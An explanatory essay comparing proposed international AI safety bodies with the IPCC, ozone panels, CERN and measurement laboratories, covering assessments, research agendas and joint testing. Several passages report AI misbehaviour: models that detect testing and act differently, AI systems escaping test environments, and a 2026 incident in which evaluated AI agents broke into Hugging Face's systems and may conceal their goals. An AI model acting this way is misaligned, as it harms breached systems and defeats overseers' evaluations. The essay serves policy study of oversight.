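# What an international AI safety body could do in technical research and cooperation, compared with existing scientific bodies

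## What an international AI safety body would be, and who does such work now

In the autumn of 2026, heads of government and scientists issued separate appeals for an international body to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The leaders' appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks for an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states. The scientists' appeal, the *October 2026 Open Letter from the Scientific Community on AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), asks for a body that would standardise good practice and record cases where an AI system escaped its test environment. Neither appeal gives the body research of its own to do or rules out such research.

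In the broad sense, an international AI safety body is any organisation of several countries, existing or proposed, with a role in making advanced AI safe. That covers a lot of ground. At one end sits a panel that reads published papers and summarises them for governments, at the other a laboratory with its own staff and computers. How the UN, standards bodies, national governments and independent evaluators will divide the work is still open, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

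### What the research consists of

Technical AI safety research is the part of AI safety that belongs to computer science, engineering and mathematics. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. There are roughly five kinds of technical AI safety research.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give a model a program with a known security hole and record whether the model finds and exploits it. Researchers also study model internals, meaning the computation that produces a model's answers, and call much of this work interpretability. They might search for an internal signal that appears when a model states something false, then alter the signal and see whether the answer changes.

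Training methods are meant to make the model itself behave better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it further to give answers like those rated highly. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, or a test computer with no internet connection. Verification tools check whether a claim about an AI system is true, or whether someone is keeping an agreement. For example, such a tool could let an inspector confirm that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size, without seeing anything else the data centre does.

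Others divide this research differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, has three headings: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Training methods fall under the first heading and evaluations under the second, while many safeguards belong under the third. The study of internals could serve all three.

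The resources a researcher needs for this work vary a good deal. One is compute, the processing power (chiefly specialised chips in data centres) that people use to train, run and test models. Another is a trained model, which consists of its weights. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes weights as the numerical parameters that define the model's behaviour. Whoever holds the weights can copy, run and alter the model, and a developer that loses control of them cannot regain it. Most developers of frontier models therefore keep the weights private and let outsiders send queries through an interface. Model access means what an outside researcher may do with a model, from sending it queries to inspecting its weights.

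Some kinds of research require more access to models than others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that researchers can develop evaluations well enough through a query interface. Detailed study of a model's internals requires its weights and design, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. So a body without the weights of any frontier model could still do useful work, though its mix of projects would differ from that of a body that had them.

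### Eight functions and four institutions

The same paper by Ho and colleagues has the most useful overview of what an international body might do. Its eleven authors include three people from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI, companies that such a body would deal with, as well as academics in political science, law and computer science. The paper lists eight functions and groups them into four possible institutions.

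| Function | What it involves | Proposed institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct or support safety research | Studying dangerous or unreliable behaviour and developing ways to reduce it | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Giving governments a shared account of the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Frontier AI Collaborative |
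| Distribute and enable access to AI | Supplying systems, plus the education and infrastructure to use them | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for development, use and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | Helping countries put the standards into practice | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Running audits and evaluations, issuing certificates or licences | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
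| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, compute and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The Commission's precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The Safety Project's precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The Collaborative's is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Governance Organization's include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues do not argue that their grouping is the best, and they leave open whether existing organisations could take on the roles. They also think some of the institutions would merge easily. For example, a Commission could start doing research to fill gaps in the evidence it reviews, or a Safety Project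 could start writing summaries.

The first four functions in the table concern research and technology, and the last four concern rules and their enforcement. A body's research role lies mostly in the first group, but it also includes the technical work that the second group depends on. Writing a sensible testing standard requires knowing which tests predict harm. Auditors need evaluations that developers can't easily game, and controlling compute requires a way to tell what a data centre is doing. Negotiating the rules and punishing those who break them are separate jobs, which matter to the research question only where they create or hinder technical work.

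In their paper, Ho and colleagues mark which functions would serve which goals. For the goal of safe development and use, they give a plain "yes" to building consensus, setting standards and supporting their implementation, but a "maybe" to safety research. They reason that an international research effort is worth having if it speeds up progress on safety or spreads the results more widely. That seems like the right test, and it is a demanding one. Someone proposing an international body has to show that the body would add something to the research that companies, universities and national governments will do anyway, not just that safety research is valuable.

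### Working in parallel and working together

Calls for "international cooperation" on AI safety often run together two activities with very different costs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate them. Coordination, in their usage, means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they then pursue independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue a shared goal jointly. Cooperation is the umbrella term for both. (They note that scholars have not settled on one usage, so other papers may swap the words around.)

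One example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good ends. They did not set up any joint effort to act on it. An example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which staff from both governments worked on the same task.

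The distinction between coordination and collaboration matters in research because they require different amounts of sharing. States can coordinate on a list of research priorities without showing each other a model, a dataset or any code. A joint test exposes more, because the partners have to agree on who runs the model and who sees the results, and some of what they learn may be commercially or militarily sensitive. A shared laboratory is collaboration throughout, and it also needs a common budget and staff. An international body with many members could therefore do nothing but coordinate, while one with four members could do a great deal of joint work.

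### Why safety research may be short of money

The usual economic case for an international effort is that safety research is a public good. One party's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and its provider cannot easily keep others from benefiting. A published method for stopping models from deceiving their users would have both properties. Ho and colleagues argue in a footnote that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and that an international project would give states a place to contribute collectively.

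Suppose a safety project costs 100 and its results would be worth 30 to each of ten states. No state would pay for it alone, because it would spend 100 to gain 30. But the results are worth 300 in total, and if the ten states split the cost, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead. In general, if a project costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of *n* states, this problem arises whenever *v* < *c* < *nv*.

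Splitting the bill ten ways is not stable, though. If one state drops out, the other nine still gain from the project at about 11 each, so it goes ahead and the dropout gets the full 30 without paying. Every other state has the same incentive to leave, until only four remain, each paying 25 and gaining 5. If one of those four left, the other three would have to pay 33 each for something worth 30, so the project would collapse and the state that left would lose its gain of 5. In this toy example, self-interest is enough to keep four members together, but a group of ten would need something more. The public-good argument therefore doesn't obviously call for a body with universal membership.

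The example can also mislead because it leaves out companies, which pay for safety research too, sometimes because it improves their products. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work that also improved performance. If a developer in the example would pay 75 for its own reasons, a single state could sensibly pay the remaining 25 alone, since it would gain 30. The shortage is then likely to be worst in research that no company can sell, and tools for verifying an international agreement seem a likely example.

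States also value results differently. Keep the total at 300, but let one state value the project at 120 and the other nine at 20 each. Now the first state pays for everything and the rest ride free, with no international body in sight. A state might even put a negative value on a project, if it expects the results to make a rival's AI more capable. (A gain in capability that results from safety research is a capability spillover.)

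The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl with contributions from over 100 experts, discusses who pays for society's resilience to AI, meaning its ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. It finds, as the theory predicts, that individual parties tend to underinvest because the benefits are diffuse, and that developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks they create. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for resilience work came to at most £4 million in total, while the pledges behind OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project come to $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but it is hard to say how much of the gap this closes because the figure covers other causes too. This evidence concerns resilience, and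 the case that technical safety research in general is underfunded rests more on the theory than on a measured shortfall.

Research funding may also not always be the bottleneck. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not get the remedies applied. More research would not have helped much in those cases. Where research is short of money, the public-good argument supports a common fund at least as well as a common laboratory.

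### Who is active now

In 2023, Ho and colleagues surveyed existing international efforts and found no safety research, only two exploratory plans. One was a British taskforce that became the UK's national AI institute later that year. More international bodies have formed since then. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two, one to assess evidence and one to build agreement among governments (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). China launched its own organisation in July 2026, according to Mills (2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

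| Body | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| National AI institutes | Government-backed bodies that test and study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") | Links national institutes, which run joint tests; called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert summary of the evidence; 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio and colleagues) |
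| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence; its three-year term began in February 2026 (Mills) |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN forum where governments try to reach shared positions (Stokel-Walker) |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Chinese-launched body with 29 signatory countries at its start (Mills) |

None of these is an international laboratory, and the hands-on work in the table happens in the national institutes and their joint tests. People hold five main positions on whether more is needed and what form it should take. Some want an assessment body like the IPCC to review research and set an agenda for it. Others would build on the network of national institutes, much as national measurement laboratories keep the world's units consistent by comparing results. A third group wants a shared research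 laboratory, usually modeled on CERN, which is the most expensive proposal. A fourth wants a technical agency like the IAEA, tied to standards and verification. A fifth thinks governments should create no new research body.

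## The case for a body that assesses evidence and sets a research agenda

An assessment body reviews existing research for governments and does none of its own. It is the least ambitious kind of new international body proposed for AI safety. Its supporters argue that it should come first, because governments that disagree about the evidence will have trouble agreeing on anything else.

Suppose two governments are negotiating a rule that developers must test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. They might disagree because the rule would cost one of them more, or because only one believes that current models give real help. A report that scientists from both countries helped write might settle the dispute about what models can do, or at least show the range of reasonable estimates. No report can settle the dispute about costs, but the negotiators could then bargain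 over costs alone.

Without a shared report, each side brings its own experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has a leading role in both existing international AI assessments, made this point in September 2026, after former employees of AI companies publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. He said in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* that the problem with shouting very loudly is that someone else can do the same.

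Assessment also costs little, and any state can take part. It needs little compute and no model weights. Hundreds of leading scientists write the IPCC's reports in their own time, according to Live Science. A state that joins gives away few secrets, since assessments draw mostly on published papers. A state with no AI industry can still contribute authors and use the result. This matters because most countries lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models themselves, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) points out. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, most in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

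### How the IPCC writes a report

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and it does no climate research of its own. The steps below follow its published procedures (IPCC, 2018).

1. Experts and government delegates meet to draft an outline, which the member governments then approve.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A government does this through its focal point, an official contact for IPCC business, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) explains in its guidance for scientists.
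3. The bureaux of the IPCC's working groups, whose members the governments elect, choose among the nominees. They appoint coordinating lead authors to run each chapter, lead authors to write it and review editors to oversee the comments.
4. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it.
5. The authors write a second draft, and this time governments review it along with the experts. The review editors check that the authors have considered every substantive comment.
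6. The authors prepare the final draft and a short summary for policymakers.
7. Government delegates approve the summary line by line. They accept the chapters behind it as a whole, without rewriting them.

Governments go further with the synthesis report that ends each cycle. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they approve its summary line by line and then adopt the longer text section by section, roughly a page at a time.

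Authors sit in on the approval session, and the summary may not contradict their chapters. Delegates can still soften or cut a good deal. In 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. But governments find the approved text hard to disown, because their own delegates agreed to each sentence. A negotiator at a climate summit can cite the summary without first having to defend it.

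The drawback of IPCC assessments is that they are slow. The fifth took six years and involved more than 830 lead authors and review editors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that a cycle usually takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

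### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments are phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a leaner arrangement. Three expert panels serve its parties: one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and one on the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Governments do not approve the panels' reports line by line. The parties must review the treaty's controls at least every four years in light of expert findings.

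Much of the panels' influence comes from what the treaty's parties do after the panels report. The parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every party without a new round of ratification. They also ask the technology panel narrow questions every year, such as whether a country that wants an exemption really has no substitute. When atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, the parties asked the panels to investigate, and by 2019 emissions were falling.

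The ozone case also complicates the claim that shared evidence has to come first, because a modest agreement based on incomplete evidence, with regular reviews written into it, was enough to start with. Governments had an international assessment from the previous year when they signed the treaty, but scientists had not yet firmly traced the Antarctic ozone hole to the chemicals it controlled. The three panels came afterwards, and the parties drew on their work when they tightened the controls in 1990 and 1992. An AI panel has no treaty of this kind to serve, and it may report when no one has a decision to make.

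### Who plans the research

The IPCC points out gaps in knowledge in its reports, but a separate body, the World Climate Research Programme, organises the research to fill them. The World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientific unions founded the programme in 1980. It identifies open problems and coordinates projects on them. In its best-known project, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, climate modelling centres run the same set of simulations on their own computers so that anyone can compare the results. National funders pay for nearly all of this work. The centres publish their results, and IPCC authors then assess them alongside other research.

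The two jobs should be kept apart because someone who runs a research programme has a stake in how its results look, and someone whose budget depends on finding gaps will tend to find a lot of them. The separation is far from complete, since many of the same scientists work for both bodies, but a government that distrusts the research programme can still read a review by an organisation that does not run it.

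AI now has two assessments and a list of research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. It mostly lacks the step between assessment and priorities, in which someone gets laboratories in many countries to run the same experiment.

### Two assessments of AI

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published short "key updates" in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

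Governments nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition. The report covers only general-purpose AI and, as Inside Privacy notes, makes no specific policy recommendations.

The UN panel has a broader remit and a more formal basis. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may also write shorter thematic briefs. Like the IPCC, they work from existing research. Their mandate excludes military AI. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly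 meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, however, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. Despite US opposition, two Americans sit on the panel, as do two Chinese members.

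Assessment is cheap, but funding for the panel was a worry from the start. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support the panel "within existing resources". According to the UN transcript of a press conference before the vote, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, and Secretary-General António Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private foundation later helped to pay, and the secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them.

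The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel says its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, and the report should inform the second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

| Assessment | Do governments approve the text? | How often it appears | Who receives it |
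| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC | Yes, the summary line by line | Every six to seven years | Governments negotiating under the UN climate convention |
| Ozone panels | No | At least every four years, plus yearly technical reports | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can tighten its controls |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Yearly, plus shorter updates | Governments at the AI summits |
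| UN panel on AI | No | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | Governments at the Global Dialogue |

The two AI assessments agree about many of the gaps in the evidence. Both say that tests of AI models are a poor guide to what will happen in use. The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evaluation gap", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The safety report adds that systematic data on how often AI causes harm, and how badly, remains scarce for most risks, and that it is not known whether current safeguards will hold for more capable systems.

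The UN panel gives more detail on why testing is hard. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, or score so well that a test no longer distinguishes between them. Some may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The panel also names seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, several of them well outside technical safety. It does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth, how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether existing rules for AI work in practice.

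The two assessments share leadership and source material, so their agreement should not be counted as two independent findings. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act. It also cites the report for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, and it helps the groups avoid contradicting each other by accident. But a sceptical government could fairly question how independent their judgements are.

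### A research agenda without a budget

A research agenda goes a step further than an evidence review because it sets out what researchers should do next. The main international attempt is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It started from the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of priorities, including those of the UK's national AI institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, the final text kept the points that had broad consensus.

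The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out of another meeting, held in May 2026. It adds societal resilience to the first edition's three priority areas, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in an individual capacity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, another series of meetings, also bring together scientists from rival states.

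Contributors set fairly specific priorities within these areas. For models whose weights anyone can download, they want developers to deliberately retrain a model for harm before releasing it, to find out the worst it could do. They also want methods that remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. To guard against loss of control, they ask for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. For AI-generated images of child abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. A funder can learn from this that another research grant may not be the best use of the money.

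It is much less clear whether any funder has changed course as a result. The 2026 contributors say in their executive summary that they hope to "inform research funding", but they do not name a grant or programme that followed from the first edition. Even if a funder did start paying for work on the list, it would be hard to tell whether the list was the reason, because the drafters took many priorities from organisations already pursuing them. The evidence does show that people from competing companies and countries can agree on a list and revise it within about a year when events call for it.

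The European Strategy for Particle Physics is an example of a research agenda that funding depends on. Physicists submit proposals and debate them at an open meeting, and a smaller group drafts a strategy. CERN's council, made up of delegates from the member states, then adopts the strategy. The council also approves CERN's budget. The top priority in the 2013 strategy was to upgrade CERN's main collider to produce far more collisions, and the council approved the upgrade in 2016. In the 2020 strategy, the council called for a feasibility study of a much larger successor, and CERN finished the study in 2025.

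The budget forces the physicists to choose. If one machine is funded first, supporters of another may wait for decades, so people argue hard over the ranking and take the result seriously. The Singapore Consensus never has to turn anything down. That probably makes consensus easier to reach, but it also makes the consensus less useful to someone deciding between two projects.

Much of European particle physics depends on one laboratory with one governing council, an advantage that AI safety lacks. A common budget for AI safety would be a far bigger step than a list of priorities. National funders could take a smaller step by reporting each year which of the Singapore priorities their grants cover. Everyone could then see which priorities were neglected, and a funder with money to spare would know where to put it.

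### Thin evidence, and evidence that companies keep

An AI panel has much less research to draw on than the IPCC, which can use many thousands of peer-reviewed papers. Convening 40 experts may still be worthwhile, even if they can only report that the answers are unknown, because governments have acted on incomplete assessments before. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take a decade or more, but governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later.

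That reply is only partly convincing. In 1990, climate scientists could use well-understood physics to predict which way temperatures would go, even though they could not yet distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. According to the International AI Safety Report, even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why a model will acquire a new ability. An assessment body can describe this gap precisely and perhaps persuade others to work on it, but it can't run the experiments needed to fill it.

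Companies hold some of the missing evidence. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the tests of their own models. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent assessment. Studying the internals of private models is even harder for outsiders. For example, to check a program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, independent scientists need deeper access than developers usually give.

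The ozone panels got around a similar problem by recruiting people from industry, who knew which substitutes worked long before anyone published the results. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and he treats this as a threat to the panel's independence. These members could also share what they know from their work, though probably only to a limited extent. Once governments had committed to phasing out the old chemicals, a firm with a good substitute gained by showing that it worked. An AI developer gains much less by publishing a test in which its model did something dangerous, and an employee who serves on the panel in a personal capacity can hardly publish it on the company's behalf.

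The most serious weakness of a body that only assesses evidence is that it cannot obtain the evidence it lacks. Its members can report that they have not seen it, as the UN panel does quite bluntly, but obtaining it requires either legal powers or an organisation that runs its own tests.

### Politics, with or without government approval

The founders of the UN panel tried to avoid the IPCC's political troubles by giving governments no say over its text. Its findings are not subject to UN review or approval either. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel, but the global North strongly opposed any government influence. The negotiators also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so at the vote in February the British representative urged the new members to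 agree among themselves how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they decided.

Politics entered in other ways, through the choice of members, as the American and Ukrainian objections show, and through the choice of words. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel adapted earlier official definitions of AI in a way that obscures the people who design and train the systems. On this reading, the apparent attempt at neutrality is itself political. Even if Salvaggio makes too much of a definition, the criticism raises a procedural point. The IPCC puts its drafts through rounds of outside review, where someone would very likely have raised the issue before publication, whereas the UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months.

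The American objection matters most in practice. The Inquirer quotes a US representative, Lovelace, as refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes may influence. This objection doesn't literally apply to the panel, which has no authority and isn't even allowed to make recommendations. But by the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. If its government rejects the assessment, the assessment can't give the main parties to a negotiation the same starting point, which is what its supporters most want from it.

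Line-by-line approval would have given the US government a reason to engage, but also the power to block any sentence it disliked. It is hard to see how a design could offer that incentive without that power. The International AI Safety Report falls somewhere in between, since governments nominate advisers who see the work but do not control it.

### Speed

An IPCC-style cycle of about six years would be far too slow for frontier AI. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in one year and, even at the slower rate, by a factor of more than 1,000 in six. The trend may not continue for that long, but a report on the systems of six years ago would still be mainly of historical interest.

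Both AI assessments are much faster than this. The best example so far is the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September the panel had published an assessment of the breach, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics, but its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

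Faster publication means less checking. The brief came out as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. That trade-off is probably acceptable for an account of a recent incident, but probably not for a claim that governments might base a treaty on.

### One process or several

These demands conflict, and Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single process can meet all of them. Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford University research group. Including more countries makes an assessment more legitimate, but slower and less clear. Covering every topic that matters to someone makes a report less coherent. Requiring peer-reviewed research excludes the most current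 information, which companies hold.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with member states deeply involved, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrow one every year on the risks of advanced AI. It would resemble the International AI Safety Report but involve more countries and have a permanent host. The paper names three possible hosts: the network of national AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies. The two teams would keep in touch, for example by sharing some experts.

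Governments built something else. The narrow report exists, and its secretariat is still in a British government institute. The UN panel also reports annually and is also run by independent scientists, but it covers everything from farming to child safety. Pouget and colleagues had warned about roughly this kind of panel, fearing that a purely scientific UN process might water down the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

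Two years on, the first fear looks exaggerated, since the panel's preliminary report and its September brief both openly discuss the danger of losing control of AI systems. The second looks more justified, because the United States, which has the most AI computing power, voted against the panel's membership. Nobody is currently producing the slow kind of report that governments negotiate and then accept as their own.

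The General Assembly could change this at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, when the panel's founding resolution allows it to reconsider the panel's terms as part of a review. It could add a round of government review to the panel's main report and allow more than a year to write it. The thematic briefs and the International AI Safety Report would cover new developments in the meantime.

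## The case for a network of national institutes that test models together

The UN panel on AI can report that developers keep most of their test results private, but it does not test models. National AI institutes often can, and some people therefore think that before governments set up anything new, they should get the existing institutes to test models in the same way, so that one country can rely on another's results.

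The institutes already have much of the access that a new body would have to negotiate. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an institute or similar organisation that tests models. The American institute has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some institutes also have legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model.

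National institutes can also work with secrets. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce in November 2024 with the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency to test models for dangers such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Checking whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon takes people who know how such weapons work, and governments seem very unlikely to lend those people to an international secretariat.

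Common methods would let more countries benefit from each test. If ten governments each want to test a new model before its release, the developer has to support ten tests, and a country without an institute gets nothing. If the ten accept each other's results, one good test might be enough for all of them. But a government will accept a foreign result only if it believes its own staff would have got roughly the same one. Laboratories that measure mass, length and time have dealt with this problem since the nineteenth century, and their system is the usual template for a network of AI institutes.

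### How measurement laboratories come to trust each other

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which 17 states founded by treaty in 1875, has a small laboratory outside Paris, but national laboratories do most of the world's high-precision measurement. They check whether they agree by measuring the same thing.

To compare mass standards, the laboratories first agree on a protocol, and one of them acts as the pilot. The pilot sends a metal weight to each of the others in turn. Each laboratory weighs it and reports a value and an uncertainty without seeing anyone else's result. If a result looks odd, the pilot may ask the laboratory to check its arithmetic, but does not say how far off the result is or in which direction. The pilot then calculates a reference value, often an average in which more precise results count for more. The Bureau publishes every laboratory's distance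 from the reference value in an open database.

Two results *x*₁ and *x*₂, with standard uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, agree if they differ by no more than about 2√(*u*₁² + *u*₂²). A larger difference means at least one laboratory has missed a source of error.

Since 1999, laboratories in this system have also recognised each other's certificates, but only for the kinds of measurement that other laboratories have reviewed and the database lists. A Korean manufacturer can have its weights calibrated in Korea, and a German customer can accept the certificate without having the weights tested again in Germany.

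In an invented example of the same exercise for AI, two institutes, A and B, give the same 200 chemistry questions to the same model. Both countries require extra safeguards for any model that gets more than 70% right. Institute A uses a short prompt and cuts off each answer after 500 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). Institute B tells the model to reason step by step and allows 4,000 tokens. The model scores 62% at A and 78% at B, so it needs extra safeguards only in B's country.

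The standard uncertainties are about 3.4 and 2.9 points, so we would expect chance to produce a gap of at most about 9 points. Because the actual gap is 16 points, Institute A reruns the test, changing one setting at a time.

| Run | Prompt | Token limit | Correct answers out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, original | Short | 500 | 124 (62%) |
| A, second run | Short | 4,000 | 140 (70%) |
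| A, third run | Step by step | 4,000 | 154 (77%) |
| B, original | Step by step | 4,000 | 156 (78%) |

The token limit caused half of the gap, because the model ran out of room before it reached an answer. The prompt caused most of the rest, and the last percentage point could easily be chance. Both institutes counted correctly, but A measured how the model does with a plain question and a low token limit, while B measured how well it does with some help. Neither country can use the other's certificates until the two governments decide which of these measurements the 70% rule refers to.

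### How the Network began, and why its name changed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding document was a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul earlier that year, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not join the network, and Kenya became the tenth member.

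The United States was the first chair. The members chose four areas to work on together: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members replaced "Safety Institutes" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" and narrowed its focus to match. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the UK AI Security Institute has since led the effort to turn members' discussions into written guidance.

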